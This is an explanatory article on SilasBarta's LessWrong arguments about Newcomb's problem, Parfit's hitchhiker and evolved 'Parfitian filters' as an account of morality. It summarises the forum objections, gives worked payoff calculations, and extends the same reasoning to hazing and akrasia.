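# SilasBarta on Newcomb's problem, Parfitian filters and morality as decision theory

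## Who was SilasBarta, and what did the user argue about Newcomb's problem?

SilasBarta was the pseudonym of a contributor to Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, and to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of it in 2009. From about 2008 to 2012, the user wrote largely about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The main posts are "Understanding your understanding" (March 2010), about what it takes to grasp a subject; "Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?" (August 2010), about the origin of moral feelings; "Hazing as Counterfactual Mugging?"; and "Real-world Newcomb-like Problems" (25 March 2011), about finding the structure of Newcomb's problem in everyday life. SilasBarta did much of the reasoning in the comments under the posts, defending to sceptical readers the idea that an act can be the best choice even when it can no longer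 bring about any benefit.

### Newcomb's problem and the theories that divide over it

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a being with an excellent record of predicting such choices predicted yours, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to one-box. Writers on LessWrong call the being Omega and usually assume it is infallible.

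The argument for taking both boxes is that Omega has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. If the opaque box is full, you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Causal decision theory (CDT) endorses this reasoning because it recommends the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause, and nothing you do today can cause yesterday's forecast.

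Evidential decision theory (EDT) has you choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Learning that you had one-boxed would give you good reason to expect a million dollars, and the strength of that reason depends on Omega's accuracy. Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice you make. One-boxing then has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars. Two-boxing yields $1,000 when Omega is right and $1,001,000 when Omega is wrong, for an expected value of 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, so p must be above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. At 80% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. *against newcomb* (2025), a blog essay that attacks SilasBarta's use of the puzzle, takes the same threshold from the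 philosopher José Luis Bermúdez.

EDT does worse on other problems. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a hidden predisposition causes both a taste for smoking and lung disease. An EDT agent may give up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence of the predisposition. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence who founded LessWrong, calls this "even crazier" than two-boxing. The post outlines his own proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), under which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted.

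Yudkowsky explains the proposal with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Even someone who knows the exact state of each machine may not know the answer. When the Martian display shows 56,088, that person learns what the Venusian one reads, though no signal has passed between the planets. A model of the situation therefore has to include the result of the multiplication as something both displays depend on. TDT treats a decision the same way. Omega's forecast and your act both depend on what your decision procedure outputs. According to the Alignment Forum entry *Newcomb's Problem*, a TDT agent therefore prefers that its algorithm output one-boxing.

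TDT adapts a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as nodes joined by arrows. To find out what an act would do, Pearl sets the act's node to a chosen value, cuts the arrows leading into it and recalculates everything downstream. In Newcomb's problem, doing this at the physical act does not change the probability that the opaque box is full. A two-boxer who reasons this way may therefore expect a fair chance of finding a million inside, which is wrong if the predictor is good. TDT instead cuts the arrows into the node for the decision procedure's output. The prediction is downstream of that node, so the probability of a full box depends on whether the agent takes one box or two. In the smoking case, the disease does not depend on the output of anyone's reasoning, so a TDT agent smokes.

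### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the hitchhiker

SilasBarta sided with the one-boxers and applied the same reasoning to two other problems. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Defecting is one point better whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent defects. Two such agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same split as in Newcomb's problem: if the players are alike enough, cooperating is better when you treat your choice as evidence about the other player's, and defecting is better when you count only your choice's effects.

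A commenter called Perplexed, who thought ordinary economic theory adequate for human behaviour, dismissed this line of thought with a joke from Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*: if everyone else were doing it, one would be a fool to do otherwise. SilasBarta answered that your choice also determines the output of every sufficiently similar decision process, so identical beings would "wake up" from the dilemma to find that all had cooperated or all had defected. SilasBarta then claimed that the conclusion still holds when the players are less alike, because someone who plays thousands of such games and thinks defection best will still meet more defecting partners than a cooperator would.

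That last step doesn't follow from correlation alone. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability q. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 5q and defecting 6 − 5q, so cooperating is better only when q exceeds 0.6. If the players match 55% of the time, defectors meet other defectors more often than cooperators do, but defecting still has the higher expected payoff. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and people who differ in upbringing and temper may well not match often enough to reach it.

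The other problem is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the usual telling, you are stranded in a desert, and a driver who reads faces well will take you to town if you sincerely promise to pay on arrival. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying. SilasBarta simplified the story in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. You are near death when Omega finds you, and it rescues you only if it predicts that, after recovering, you will give it one cent from your bank account. The two of you never speak, so you have no promise to keep and no reputation to protect. According to a footnote, the price is absurdly low to make sure that the reader's intuitions respond.

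A CDT agent who woke up in safety would keep the cent, because paying would cause nothing good. Omega foresees this and does not rescue the agent. On Yudkowsky's account, EDT fails too, because the survivor already knows about the rescue and refusing to pay would no longer be evidence against it. Yudkowsky lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, since the output "pay" appears in both Omega's forecast and the later act. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a related proposal by LessWrong contributors, you choose the policy that looks best before you learn which situation you are in. By that standard, "pay if rescued" beats "refuse if rescued" by the value of a life minus one cent.

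SilasBarta added that Omega rescues anyone from the desert who would pay, whatever their reasons. A survivor might pay out of honour, gratitude, fear of hellfire, or simply because they like giving money to beings like Omega. This fits the limits Yudkowsky set for TDT, which covers problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision you make but not otherwise on the algorithm that produces it.

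A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* showed why those limits matter by imagining a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with the payoffs used above. You submit a program to play against Omega's programs, which run TDT. Omega's programs read your program's code but have no information about whether they are facing it or one another in a given match. If you enter a CDT program, they calculate that cooperating is worth 2.5 on average and defecting only 1, because they all use the same reasoning. They cooperate and your program defects, so it gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. The published reply conceded that this case falls outside the intended class, since the opponents respond to how your decision depends on theirs. SilasBarta's Omega does not respond to that dependence, so the claim about reasons holds for it.

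### Does a mediocre Omega change the answer?

Another user, Perplexed, disliked every example involving an omniscient being. SilasBarta replied that omniscience was only the extreme end of a scale, and that paying would remain optimal "even if Omega were only 90% accurate, or 60%". The comment includes no calculation, but a simple one can test the claim.

Let the rescue be worth V to you, let the price be c, and let Omega judge you correctly with probability p whether you are a payer or a refuser. Death in the desert counts as zero. Omega rescues a payer with probability p, so a payer can expect p(V − c). It rescues a refuser only by mistake, with probability 1 − p, so a refuser can expect (1 − p)V. Payers do better when

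V > pc / (2p − 1), for any p above one half.

With p = 0.6 and c = 1 cent, the right-hand side is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3 cents. Anyone who values staying alive at more than 3 cents is better off as a payer, so SilasBarta's claim holds by a wide margin. At 90% accuracy the threshold falls to about 1.1 cents, and at 51% it rises to 25.5 cents. At 50% no value of V is high enough, because payers and refusers have the same chance of rescue and only the payers lose money.

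This result depends heavily on the low price. Rearranged, the formula gives the highest price worth paying as (2p − 1)/p of the rescue's value, which is one third when Omega is 60% accurate and eight ninths when it is 90% accurate. If a 60% accurate Omega asked for half of what your life is worth to you, refusers would do better on average. Omega's accuracy therefore limits how large a sacrifice this kind of argument can support, though a quick reading of SilasBarta's comment might suggest that accuracy is irrelevant.

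A defender of CDT can also accept every figure above. The calculation compares two kinds of people before the rescue, so it cannot refute a defender who says that it is good to be a payer but still irrational to pay once you are safe. SilasBarta thought there was nothing to dispute, because being someone who pays in that situation is the same as paying when it arises.

### Perplexed's objection and the robot in the desert

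A less accurate Omega did not satisfy the reader Perplexed, who found it strange that a later choice seemed to influence an earlier prediction. Perplexed thought lowering the accuracy would only make this supernatural influence harder to detect in an experiment.

SilasBarta answered that the prediction and the act have a common cause. Your state of mind before the prediction leads to both Omega's prediction and your later act, so no causation needs to run backwards in time. The philosophers Viger, Hoefer and Viger defend one-boxing along similar lines. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs its follow-through after the ball has gone, and argue that a rational person's states of mind cohere over time in a way that links the choice to the prediction through a common cause.

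The reply refutes the charge of magic, but it does not by itself show that one-boxing is right. The smoking case has a common cause too, and under Yudkowsky's theory you should still smoke there. The cases differ because Omega's forecast tracks the reasoning itself. In SilasBarta's next example, which illustrates this, you are Omega and the traveller is a computer program. You read its source code, work out whether it will pay after waking up, and decide on the rescue accordingly. If the code contains random steps, you work out the probability of payment instead. SilasBarta held that the program still makes a choice, in basically the same sense as a person would, and asked where the reverse causation was supposed to be. *Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life* (2026) likewise points out that the prediction is no longer mysterious when the player is a deterministic AI.

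*against newcomb* argues that nobody can rationally believe they are in Newcomb's problem. According to the essay, if the mechanism tying the prediction to the act bypasses your deliberation, you have no real decision to make, and if it leaves your deliberation effective, you cannot know before deciding that the prediction will match. The program in the example seems to be a counterexample to the second claim. Its deliberation is effective, and the prediction is reliable because the predictor has traced that deliberation to the end. A program that knew its code had been read could know the prediction was reliable before it finished computing what to do.

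Perplexed, who already believed that free choice and determinism are compatible, then restated the objection in terms of Pearl's diagrams. Perplexed argued that anyone who wants to treat a decision as free should cut the arrows as close to the act as possible, and that TDT cuts them too far upstream. On this view, if the agent's code is fixed and published, the real free decision belongs to whoever designed the agent. In Perplexed's example, a robot in the desert needs its battery charged. A motorist stops, looks up the specifications for its model number, learns that this robot does not return favours, and drives on. Perhaps the designer will build the next one differently. Perplexed saw no paradox in this and wondered why anyone would bother with Omega.

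The story supports SilasBarta more than Perplexed seems to have intended. The motorist predicts the robot without any magic, and a robot that repaid favours would have got its charge, which is most of what SilasBarta had been claiming. The remaining dispute is over whose decision it is. The robot's choice can be credited to its designer, but a human hitchhiker has no designer and still has to decide whether to pay the cent. Even the robot, if it can reason at all, needs some method for reaching its answer, and the designer needs to know which method to install. *notes on can you control the past*, a later discussion of the same puzzle, instead attributes the full box to a certain algorithm that one-boxes. It describes the person as a longer calculation wrapped around that algorithm, so it is a bit odd to say that the person filled the box.

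One reply asked whether the point of the exercise was to explain to the robot why nobody was charging its battery. Perplexed called this either "profound" or "absurd". Perplexed had previously seen no need for a theory covering both designer and robot, but was no longer sure.

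## Are moral feelings the work of a decision theory that evolution selected?

Omega rescues only people who would pay afterwards and leaves the rest to die in the desert. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta called such a situation a Parfitian filter, because only minds willing to give something up for a benefit they have already received can get through. The post argues that human ancestors passed through many such filters, and that their descendants inherited a readiness to do things that no longer bring them any benefit. They experience this readiness, according to the post, as a feeling that they ought to do those things.

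### Natural selection in the role of Omega

On this account, genes pass on a rough, compressed version of a decision theory. If the creatures they build repeatedly face Parfitian filters, only the genes that build payers will last.

SilasBarta's main example is parental care. Raising children is demanding, and parents without a strong enough innate desire to do it left fewer descendants, so the desire is now common. After a comment from a reader, pjeby, SilasBarta added a note explaining the parallel with Parfit's hitchhiker. Natural selection plays Omega, and the mind that the genes build is the hitchhiker. Copying the genes into a new generation corresponds to the rescue, and caring for the children corresponds to the payment. A mind faces the decision about caring only if it already had the right decision theory.

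Not everything that selection favours involves a Parfitian filter. When a reader asked about animals that evolved to judge fruit by its colour, SilasBarta answered that this case doesn't qualify, because a self-interested animal could recognise that looking for ripe fruit benefits it. Benefits to the parent don't explain the care that parents actually give, unless the parent also values the child for its own sake.

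### Drescher's two kinds of link

SilasBarta took the general framework from chapter 7 of Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*. A causal means-end link, or CaMEL, exists when your choice helps cause a goal, as watering a plant helps it grow. A subjunctive acausal means-end link, or SAMEL, exists when a goal depends on what you would choose, though your choice does not cause it. The hitchhiker's survival depends in this way on the later payment. Drescher argued that people tend to call an act "selfish" if it considers only causal links and "ethical" if it implicitly respects the subjunctive ones as well.

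Two dilemmas about ice cream illustrate the difference. In Dilemma A, you choose a flavour and lose nothing by considering only what each choice would cause. In Dilemma B, eating your favourite flavour instead of your second favourite would shorten another person's life. SilasBarta argued that an ideal agent would see that choosing the favourite suggests others in the same position will do the same, and already have, for the same reason. Presumably this matters to you because one of those people could be shortening your life. Drescher also held that the person you help need not be the one who helps you, and compared the result to the Golden Rule.

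Dilemma B, however, exposes a weakness in the theory. If you know that nobody else's dessert will ever threaten you, the subjunctive link gives you no selfish reason to hold back, but most people would still think it monstrous to take the favourite flavour. SilasBarta could reply that the feeling is a general product of past filters and arises even where no link exists. That would still explain where the feeling came from, but it would give up the claim that acting on it is optimal in this case.

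### Moral verdicts without consequences

Joshua Greene took a harsher view of such feelings in his dissertation on morality. He reviewed experiments in which people judge a moral dilemma and then justify their verdict. People normally justify a verdict by citing a bad consequence, so the experimenters write the story to rule that consequence out. The subjects keep their verdict anyway. One reply, which Greene took from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, was "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Greene inferred that people rely too heavily on poor intuitions and that moral discussion needs fundamental change.

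SilasBarta instead inferred that if some of the best choices cause no future benefit, people who make them won't be able to point to one. And if evolution produced the disposition to make such choices long before anyone could examine their own reasons, people will feel its force without knowing its basis. You would then expect them to stick to the choice even when the consequence disappears, and to put it in a special category called "morality". Drescher had similarly speculated that natural selection favoured minds that act on means-end links whether or not the links are causal. Drescher thought that people perceive an "inherent deservedness" in others when they don't recognise a subjunctive link for what it is.

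This does show that people who cannot name a consequence to justify a moral verdict are not necessarily irrational. But SilasBarta conceded that not everyone who falls back on moral principles is acting optimally, and gave no way to tell which verdicts are good. People would find it just as hard to explain a verdict that came from a useless inherited disgust. One reader suggested that much of morality may be a by-product of traits that were useful for other reasons. To defend a particular verdict, you would have to identify the goal that depends on it and show how, and SilasBarta did not do this for any of the cases Greene discussed.

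### Caring, or a filtered decision theory?

SilasBarta compared two explanations for the behavior of the hitchhiker, parents, and prisoners who refuse to betray each other. The caring explanation is that they value others for their own sake: the rescued hitchhiker wants Omega to have the cent, parents want their children to do well, and the prisoner would be hurt to see an accomplice in jail. The filter explanation is that they value only themselves but use a decision theory that survived selection. SilasBarta insisted that this was not meant to insult parents, and argued that loving parents act just as a self-interested being with a good decision theory would.

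Yudkowsky had argued that the usual story of the Prisoner's Dilemma is misleading because real people care about their accomplices, so the prison terms don't capture what they want. SilasBarta agreed at first, but later suggested that the prison terms might accurately reflect what people want, and that their loyalty might come from the way they decide.

Since the two explanations predict the same acts, SilasBarta chose between them by simplicity, citing minimum message length in the comments. Under this rule, the best theory is the one that gives the shortest total description of the theory plus the data. The caring explanation adds a terminal value, something a person wants for its own sake, while the filter explanation adds only the condition that the person's decision theory passed the filter. According to a footnote, that condition adds no complexity, because both explanations have to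 assume it and further implications of an existing assumption don't count against a theory.

By the same reasoning, though, the caring explanation needs no extra assumption either. If selection restricts parents to decision theories that can survive it, it also restricts them to values that can survive it, and concern for one's children would be an obvious example. A reader made much the same argument, on the grounds that such concern has an evolutionary advantage. SilasBarta answered that the advantage comes from the act of caring for others at a sacrifice to oneself, and that we can't tell from the act whether a value or a decision theory produced it. That is true, but it doesn't favor either explanation.

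Perplexed, who defended ordinary economic theory, thought observation could decide between the two explanations, since economists infer what people value from what they choose. SilasBarta replied that the same choices can fit more than one set of values. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or may like both equally and think the apple is easier to get. Similarly, a parent's sacrifice could reflect love for the child or a different way of weighing the outcomes linked to each choice.

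One reader complained that SilasBarta's filter explanation never specified which decision theory parents use. The reader called the answer "decision theories that give weight to SAMELs" borderline tautological, because a Parfitian filter by definition removes theories that give SAMELs no weight. SilasBarta replied that there was little point in narrowing the set, because many kinds of reasoning lead to the same act. In this reply, the substantive claim was that a good self-interested decision theory weighs acausal consequences equally with causal ones, and that doing so coincides with what people call morality.

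Perplexed asked how much weight SAMELs should get, and whether you need to know evolutionary history to work it out. SilasBarta considered the exact weight beyond the scope of the post. But a theory of parental behaviour has to distinguish a parent who would give up a meal from one who would give up their life, and explain why they do it for their own child and not for a stranger's. The caring explanation puts this information into the parent's values, while the filter explanation would have to put it into the decision theory, so it still needs the assumption.

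The filter explanation could still be shorter if one rule did the work of many values. Suppose that each separate value takes t bits to describe and there are k of them, such as gratitude, honour, loyalty and parental love. Suppose also that a general rule about SAMELs takes r bits, plus e bits to fit it to each case. The rule gives the shorter description when

r + ke < kt.

If e is smaller than t, the rule wins once there are enough cases. SilasBarta had this kind of saving in mind, and said that the rule avoids having to "single out each intuition and elevate it to a terminal value". But the argument works only if the cases share one mechanism. A reader pointed out that the tongue detects sweetness, not healthfulness, even though selection for healthy eating produced the sense. SilasBarta then partly agreed that the general disposition to act on SAMELs is probably not what moves people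 to have and raise children. That removes the post's main example from the cases the rule was supposed to cover.

### Honour, bees and Hamilton's rule

Perplexed thought that standard economics could handle all three cases. In Perplexed's version of the hitchhiker story, the traveller promises to pay, and a driver with ordinary human abilities judges from the traveller's body language that the promise is sincere. The traveller later pays because breaking a promise would feel worse than losing the money. On this account, selection shaped the body language, the skill of reading it and an "honor module" that makes broken promises painful, but the traveller still uses ordinary decision theory.

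SilasBarta replied that the difficulty of lying is itself a case of Parfitian filtering. At the moment of payment you would prefer to be a good liar, but people treated you well earlier because you are a bad one. In SilasBarta's version the traveller makes no promise, so the honour module would have to make people value keeping "a promise that was never received". Perplexed found that version totally unrealistic and refused to consider it, arguing that selection could act only on situations that people met often, and that those involved spoken promises. Perplexed's account is better for dealings between people because it identifies a mechanism and doesn't require the driver to have special powers.

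Perplexed also offered a parable from biology. You are a red flower in a field of red flowers, and a bee has just delivered the pollen you wanted. You still have a reason to give the bee nectar, even though making it takes resources. The other flowers are your siblings, and if your genes make you cheat the bee, theirs make them do the same. After finding a few flowers without nectar, the bee moves to the white ones in the next field, and the following year there are no red flowers. SilasBarta accepted the parable as very similar to the parental case. It has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem, where you decide whether to give something in return for a benefit you have already received, but the bee doesn't need to predict anything.

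The theory behind the parable is kin selection, which William Hamilton published in 1964. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where c is the helper's loss in reproduction, b is the relative's gain, and r is their relatedness, which is one half for parent and child. Parental sacrifice therefore spreads when the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. Perplexed explained that biologists had long taken parental care for granted until Hamilton showed that it was one case of a broader pattern that includes siblings and cousins.

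Hamilton's rule supplies the weights that SilasBarta left out, and it uses only ordinary causation, because helping causes more copies of the helper's genes to survive. Another reader asked what the post added to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, a popular book on gene-centred evolution. SilasBarta replied that it explained why moral reasoning feels different from other reasoning, and that it pictured people as having few terminal values. The first would be an addition, because Hamilton's rule explains why helping spreads but not how it feels. The second depends on the disputed argument from simplicity.

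### Is natural selection enough like Omega?

Evolution has produced many arms races in which one organism develops a signal and another evolves to fake it. One commenter concluded that an organism could pass any Parfitian filter by fooling Omega, and would then do better than one that actually paid. A perfect predictor can't be fooled, by definition, but human drivers can, so the objection applies to filters that consist of other people's judgments. Parental care is harder to fake, because a neglected child may die whatever its parents pretend, although cuckoos leave descendants without raising them by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

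Another reader broke the hitchhiker's story into steps: Omega examines the agent and offers a deal, the agent accepts, Omega provides the benefit, and the agent pays. The reader objected that natural selection never examines anyone and is a process like supply and demand. SilasBarta answered that Omega could also be an impersonal process, and that the post's version deliberately left out the offer and acceptance. This seems right, but the hitchhiker has a reason to pay only because Omega's decision depended on the hitchhiker's reasoning. The reply does not show that natural selection depends on a parent's reasoning in the same way.

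LessWrong users discussed this question in early 2011. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Omega offers you two boxes containing $100 each and lets you take both or only Box B. Omega then tells you that you were created by Prometheus, a good but imperfect predictor who created only people he expected to take Box B alone. The essay then replaces Prometheus with evolution, nicknamed Azathoth, and argues that if you would give up $100 to have been created by Prometheus, you should also try to have as many descendants as possible, even when that conflicts with morality. It ends with a request for readers to refute the argument.

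Several readers replied that evolution contains no model of you. One considered a case in which you have a 95% chance of making the same choice as your parents. Your choice would normally be good evidence about theirs, but you already know they had children because you exist, so your decision can't change the probability that they did. Another reader compared the case to the smoking problem. If your genes incline you to defy your reproductive drives, obeying those drives won't change your genes, just as giving up smoking wouldn't remove the predisposition.

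SilasBarta replied that "I already exist" would also justify taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where you can see the million. Parfit's hitchhiker also knows about the rescue before paying, so SilasBarta could not rely on that reply alone. But Omega's forecast depends on the hitchhiker's reasoning, whereas natural selection depends only on what ancestors did. A TDT agent could therefore pay Omega without feeling that it owes natural selection anything.

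This is a problem for the filter explanation, because a parent who cared only about themselves and reasoned by TDT would have no evident reason to feed the baby. A reader of SilasBarta's post had already remarked that no proposed decision theory would have the property the post needed. Selection plainly favours creatures that feed their young, but feeding them may not be the best choice for a selfish parent, since the genes can benefit at the parent's expense.

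### Neglected children and reluctant parents

One reader pointed out that the hitchhiker pays the predictor who made the rescue but would not pay "Nomega", a predictor who was never there. The reader argued that if people make sacrifices for their children even when their own parents made none for them, caring is the better explanation. SilasBarta agreed about the first animal in a lineage to care for its young, and attributed its behaviour to a random change. In later generations, however, each carer would owe its existence to earlier care. This doesn't quite cover a devoted parent who grew up neglected, unless the debt is to more distant ancestors, in which case the payment has little to do with what that person's own parents did.

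One sceptical commenter was partly persuaded. The commenter reasoned that if concern for children were a terminal value, you would not expect to find adults of breeding age who don't want any. Some of these adults have children anyway and then care for them, which the commenter thought SilasBarta's theory explained better. The commenter still wanted more time to think about the larger claim.

A point Perplexed made elsewhere in the thread weakens this evidence. A utility function ranks states of the world, and the birth of a child changes the state of the world without changing the function. You can care deeply about any child you have without wanting to have one, just as you can want to keep a promise without wanting to make more promises. The caring explanation can therefore also account for reluctant but devoted parents.

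### Later uses of the idea

In January 2011, the LessWrong user Tesseract asked why anyone should be moral in a post titled "Deontological Decision Theory and The Solution to Morality". One example was a student tempted to cheat in an exam. One student's cheating would harm nobody, but if every student reasoned this way, teachers would impose harsh controls and the whole class would be worse off. Tesseract concluded that you should adopt the beliefs that would work best if all rational agents adopted them. In the comments, Tesseract said that Dilemma B was the same idea as the cheating example. SilasBarta, who thought the two posts made similar points, advised Tesseract to make clear that one student's decision does not cause the others'. In the same thread, SilasBarta called ethics instrumental, meaning a way to achieve other goals.

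The post was poorly received, and Tesseract deleted it. Tesseract also regretted blurring the claim that ideal agents should be moral with the claim that this is why humans are moral. The same distinction matters for SilasBarta's theory, in which "optimal" describes both what helps genes spread and what a self-interested person has reason to do.

orthonormal (2012), in *Decision Theories*, an introduction for LessWrong readers, developed only the claim about ideal agents. The closing passage of *Decision Theories* suggests that if you put what people want into a theory such as TDT, many basic moral rules may come out, much as cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It refers readers to Drescher's book, and the introduction also links to SilasBarta's post. In the comments, orthonormal called the idea speculation and said that if the results failed to match moral intuitions, ethics would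 need some other foundation. This version makes no claim about natural selection, so the objections to casting evolution as Omega don't touch it. It also leaves unexplained why people have moral feelings in the first place.

Richard Ngo has also derived honesty, fairness and other cooperative principles from decision theory, and has asked whether to treat them as values or strategies. To Ngo, treating them as both looks like double-counting, which is close to SilasBarta's complaint about extra terminal values. But Ngo also suggests that evolution's most robust way to produce cooperation was to make people care about such things for their own sake. On this view, love may have begun as a strategy for building stronger relationships, but most people would still want it in the world if it stopped being useful.

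## Do everyday situations have the structure of Newcomb's problem?

SilasBarta thought that the puzzles about Omega exaggerate a pattern in ordinary life. The first worked example was hazing, in which established members of a group abuse newcomers who later do the same to others. Its structure comes from counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009.

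### From counterfactual mugging to hazing

Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You know that Omega is honest, and you will never meet it again.

Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100. Parfit's hitchhiker gets his life in return for the cent, but here only a version of you who saw heads benefits. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel worlds, to rule out the idea that this other self might exist in one of them.

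According to *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong reference entry, CDT and EDT agents keep their money and a UDT agent pays. TDT's answer is unclear, though Yudkowsky argued for paying if Omega makes such offers regularly. People generally agree that you should commit to paying in advance if you get the chance, but disagree about what to do if you never did.

SilasBarta's "Hazing as Counterfactual Mugging?" followed in October 2010. It describes a line of agents, each of whom decides whether to haze the next and cannot punish the one before. Every agent most prefers not to be hazed, but one who is hazed would rather haze the next agent than not. The question is whether an agent who has just been hazed should haze the next.

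SilasBarta answered that a CDT agent hazes, because its own suffering is already fixed, and that a UDT agent never does. SilasBarta wasn't sure about an EDT agent but thought it would haze too, since it would prefer to learn that it had got something out of a bad situation. A TDT agent would probably stop, because if agents like it thought stopping was best, nobody would have hazed it. SilasBarta called this last answer questionable, having also claimed in the post that the hazing problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging.

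Suppose that escaping hazing is worth 10, being hazed and then hazing others is worth 3, and being hazed and then stopping is worth 0. A CDT agent who has been hazed compares 3 with 0 and hazes. But if the whole line shares one policy, each victim gets 3 if they all haze, and the agents get 10 if nobody passes it on. SilasBarta claimed that hazing leaves the average agent worse off however large the gap between the payoffs for hazing and stopping.

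That is true only if the agents are very alike. Let q be the probability that the agent before you had the same policy as you, and assume that this agent was also hazed. Before you know whether you will be hazed, a policy of stopping is worth 10q and a policy of hazing is worth 10(1 − q) + 3q, or 10 − 7q. Stopping is better when q exceeds 10/17, or about 0.59. If hazing the next agent brought your total to 9 instead of 3, q would have to exceed 10/11, or about 0.91.

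### Objections to the hazing problem

One reader thought the hazing case was closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to counterfactual mugging. On this view, a TDT agent won't haze if the previous agent is similar enough for the TDT agent to cooperate with it in that dilemma. Another reader objected that the order of events destroys the symmetry, as though one prisoner had heard the other's answer before choosing. The reply was that a TDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to, so it cooperates even after seeing the other prisoner cooperate. But it should still defect against a "cooperating rock", which cooperates no matter what anyone else is like.

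Another reader used ordinary game theory to ask what an agent who has never been hazed would prefer to do, which SilasBarta's ranking leaves open. Suppose such agents slightly prefer not to haze. Then the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own, is for everyone to haze only if they were hazed. The first agent has no predecessor, so hazing never starts. If such agents slightly prefer to haze, everyone hazes. A tiny change in one preference therefore changes the outcome from no hazing to universal hazing. The reader took this as a sign that the problem was badly formulated, and it does show that the scenario needs a starting point. But the dilemma remains, because when everyone hazes, all but the first agent would still do better if nobody did.

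SilasBarta claimed that hazing, cycles of abuse and akrasia (acting against your own judgement) have the same structure. In each, you learn that you are in a losing position, and if you grab a little more there, you take a larger amount from versions of yourself who might have won. In February 2011, under a post about a variant called "Extremely Counterfactual Mugging", a reader raised the most damaging objection, that a hazer is not a version of the victim and the two decisions are too weakly correlated for the argument to work.

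SilasBarta replied that the hazer only has to be in a symmetrical position, with the same incentives and preferences, and that the correlation depends partly on whether people believe in it. The user conceded that real hazing may differ too much from the idealised case. But even perfectly correlated agents could condemn themselves to endless hazing if their decision theory gave a different answer once they knew they had lost.

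This defends the idealised problem, but real victims have relevant evidence. If you are inclined to stop the hazing, being hazed suggests that the person who hazed you was not like you. A UDT agent deliberately sets such evidence aside, but a person judging how closely their choice matches a stranger's has less justification for ignoring it.

In akrasia the agents are the same person on different days, so the correlation should be stronger. SilasBarta described the addict as the victim of an earlier self's hazing. The addict would most like not to be addicted but, once addicted, prefers feeding the habit to going without. A commenter on *Real-world Newcomb-like Problems* argued that nothing here is acausal, since the pain of quitting causes the later gain. On this view, the problem is hyperbolic discounting. People discount delays in the near future more steeply than the same delays further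 off, so they plan to quit tomorrow and change their minds when tomorrow comes. The solution would be CDT with exponential discounting, which shrinks value by the same proportion each day. SilasBarta answered that even an exponential discounter can wish that an earlier self had done what the present self doesn't want to do.

The figures from the hazing example support the commenter's view. Suppose one day of abstinence ends the habit for good, and each day counts for a fraction d of the day before it. Quitting loses 3 today and gains 7 on every later day, for a total later gain of 7d/(1 − d), so it is worthwhile whenever d is above 0.3. Anyone who gives tomorrow even a third of today's weight has an ordinary causal reason to quit. Someone whose d is below 0.3 would feed the habit every day while wishing they had quit the day before. But this isn't akrasia, because they act on their own judgement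 each time.

### The common formula

*Real-world Newcomb-like Problems* lists fifteen situations, roughly from the most realistic (natural selection) to the least (counterfactual mugging). In all of them, according to SilasBarta, you can get a larger benefit only if you would cause yourself harm in some of the possible outcomes, including bad ones. The benefit can be just an improvement in your chances, and many of the links between the benefit and your willingness to cause yourself harm exist because your decisions are correlated with other people's.

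A footnote restricts "cause" to effects that lie in the future or, in timeless theories, to effects that are downstream, in a causal diagram, of the smallest set of nodes that screens off what you know about them. Screening off means that once you know those nodes, nothing else would tell you more about the effect. In this sense, one-boxing doesn't cause Omega to fill the opaque box, though it may be natural to say that it does.

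One commenter noticed that the formula also fits a plain gamble in which you lose $5 on one result and win $6 on another. SilasBarta accepted that a gamble with a larger prize than stake would match, and added that with a big enough prize it becomes counterfactual mugging. This is a large concession, because the formula leaves out when you decide. A CDT agent will take a good bet before the coin lands, but counterfactual mugging is hard because you have to decide afterwards, without having agreed to anything.

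Another commenter argued that many of the examples merely redescribe ordinary problems in the language of TDT. A case is like Newcomb's problem only if CDT fails in it. SilasBarta thought CDT did fail in these cases, because people who consider only what their acts cause tend to live in a world where communication is harder and trade costs more.

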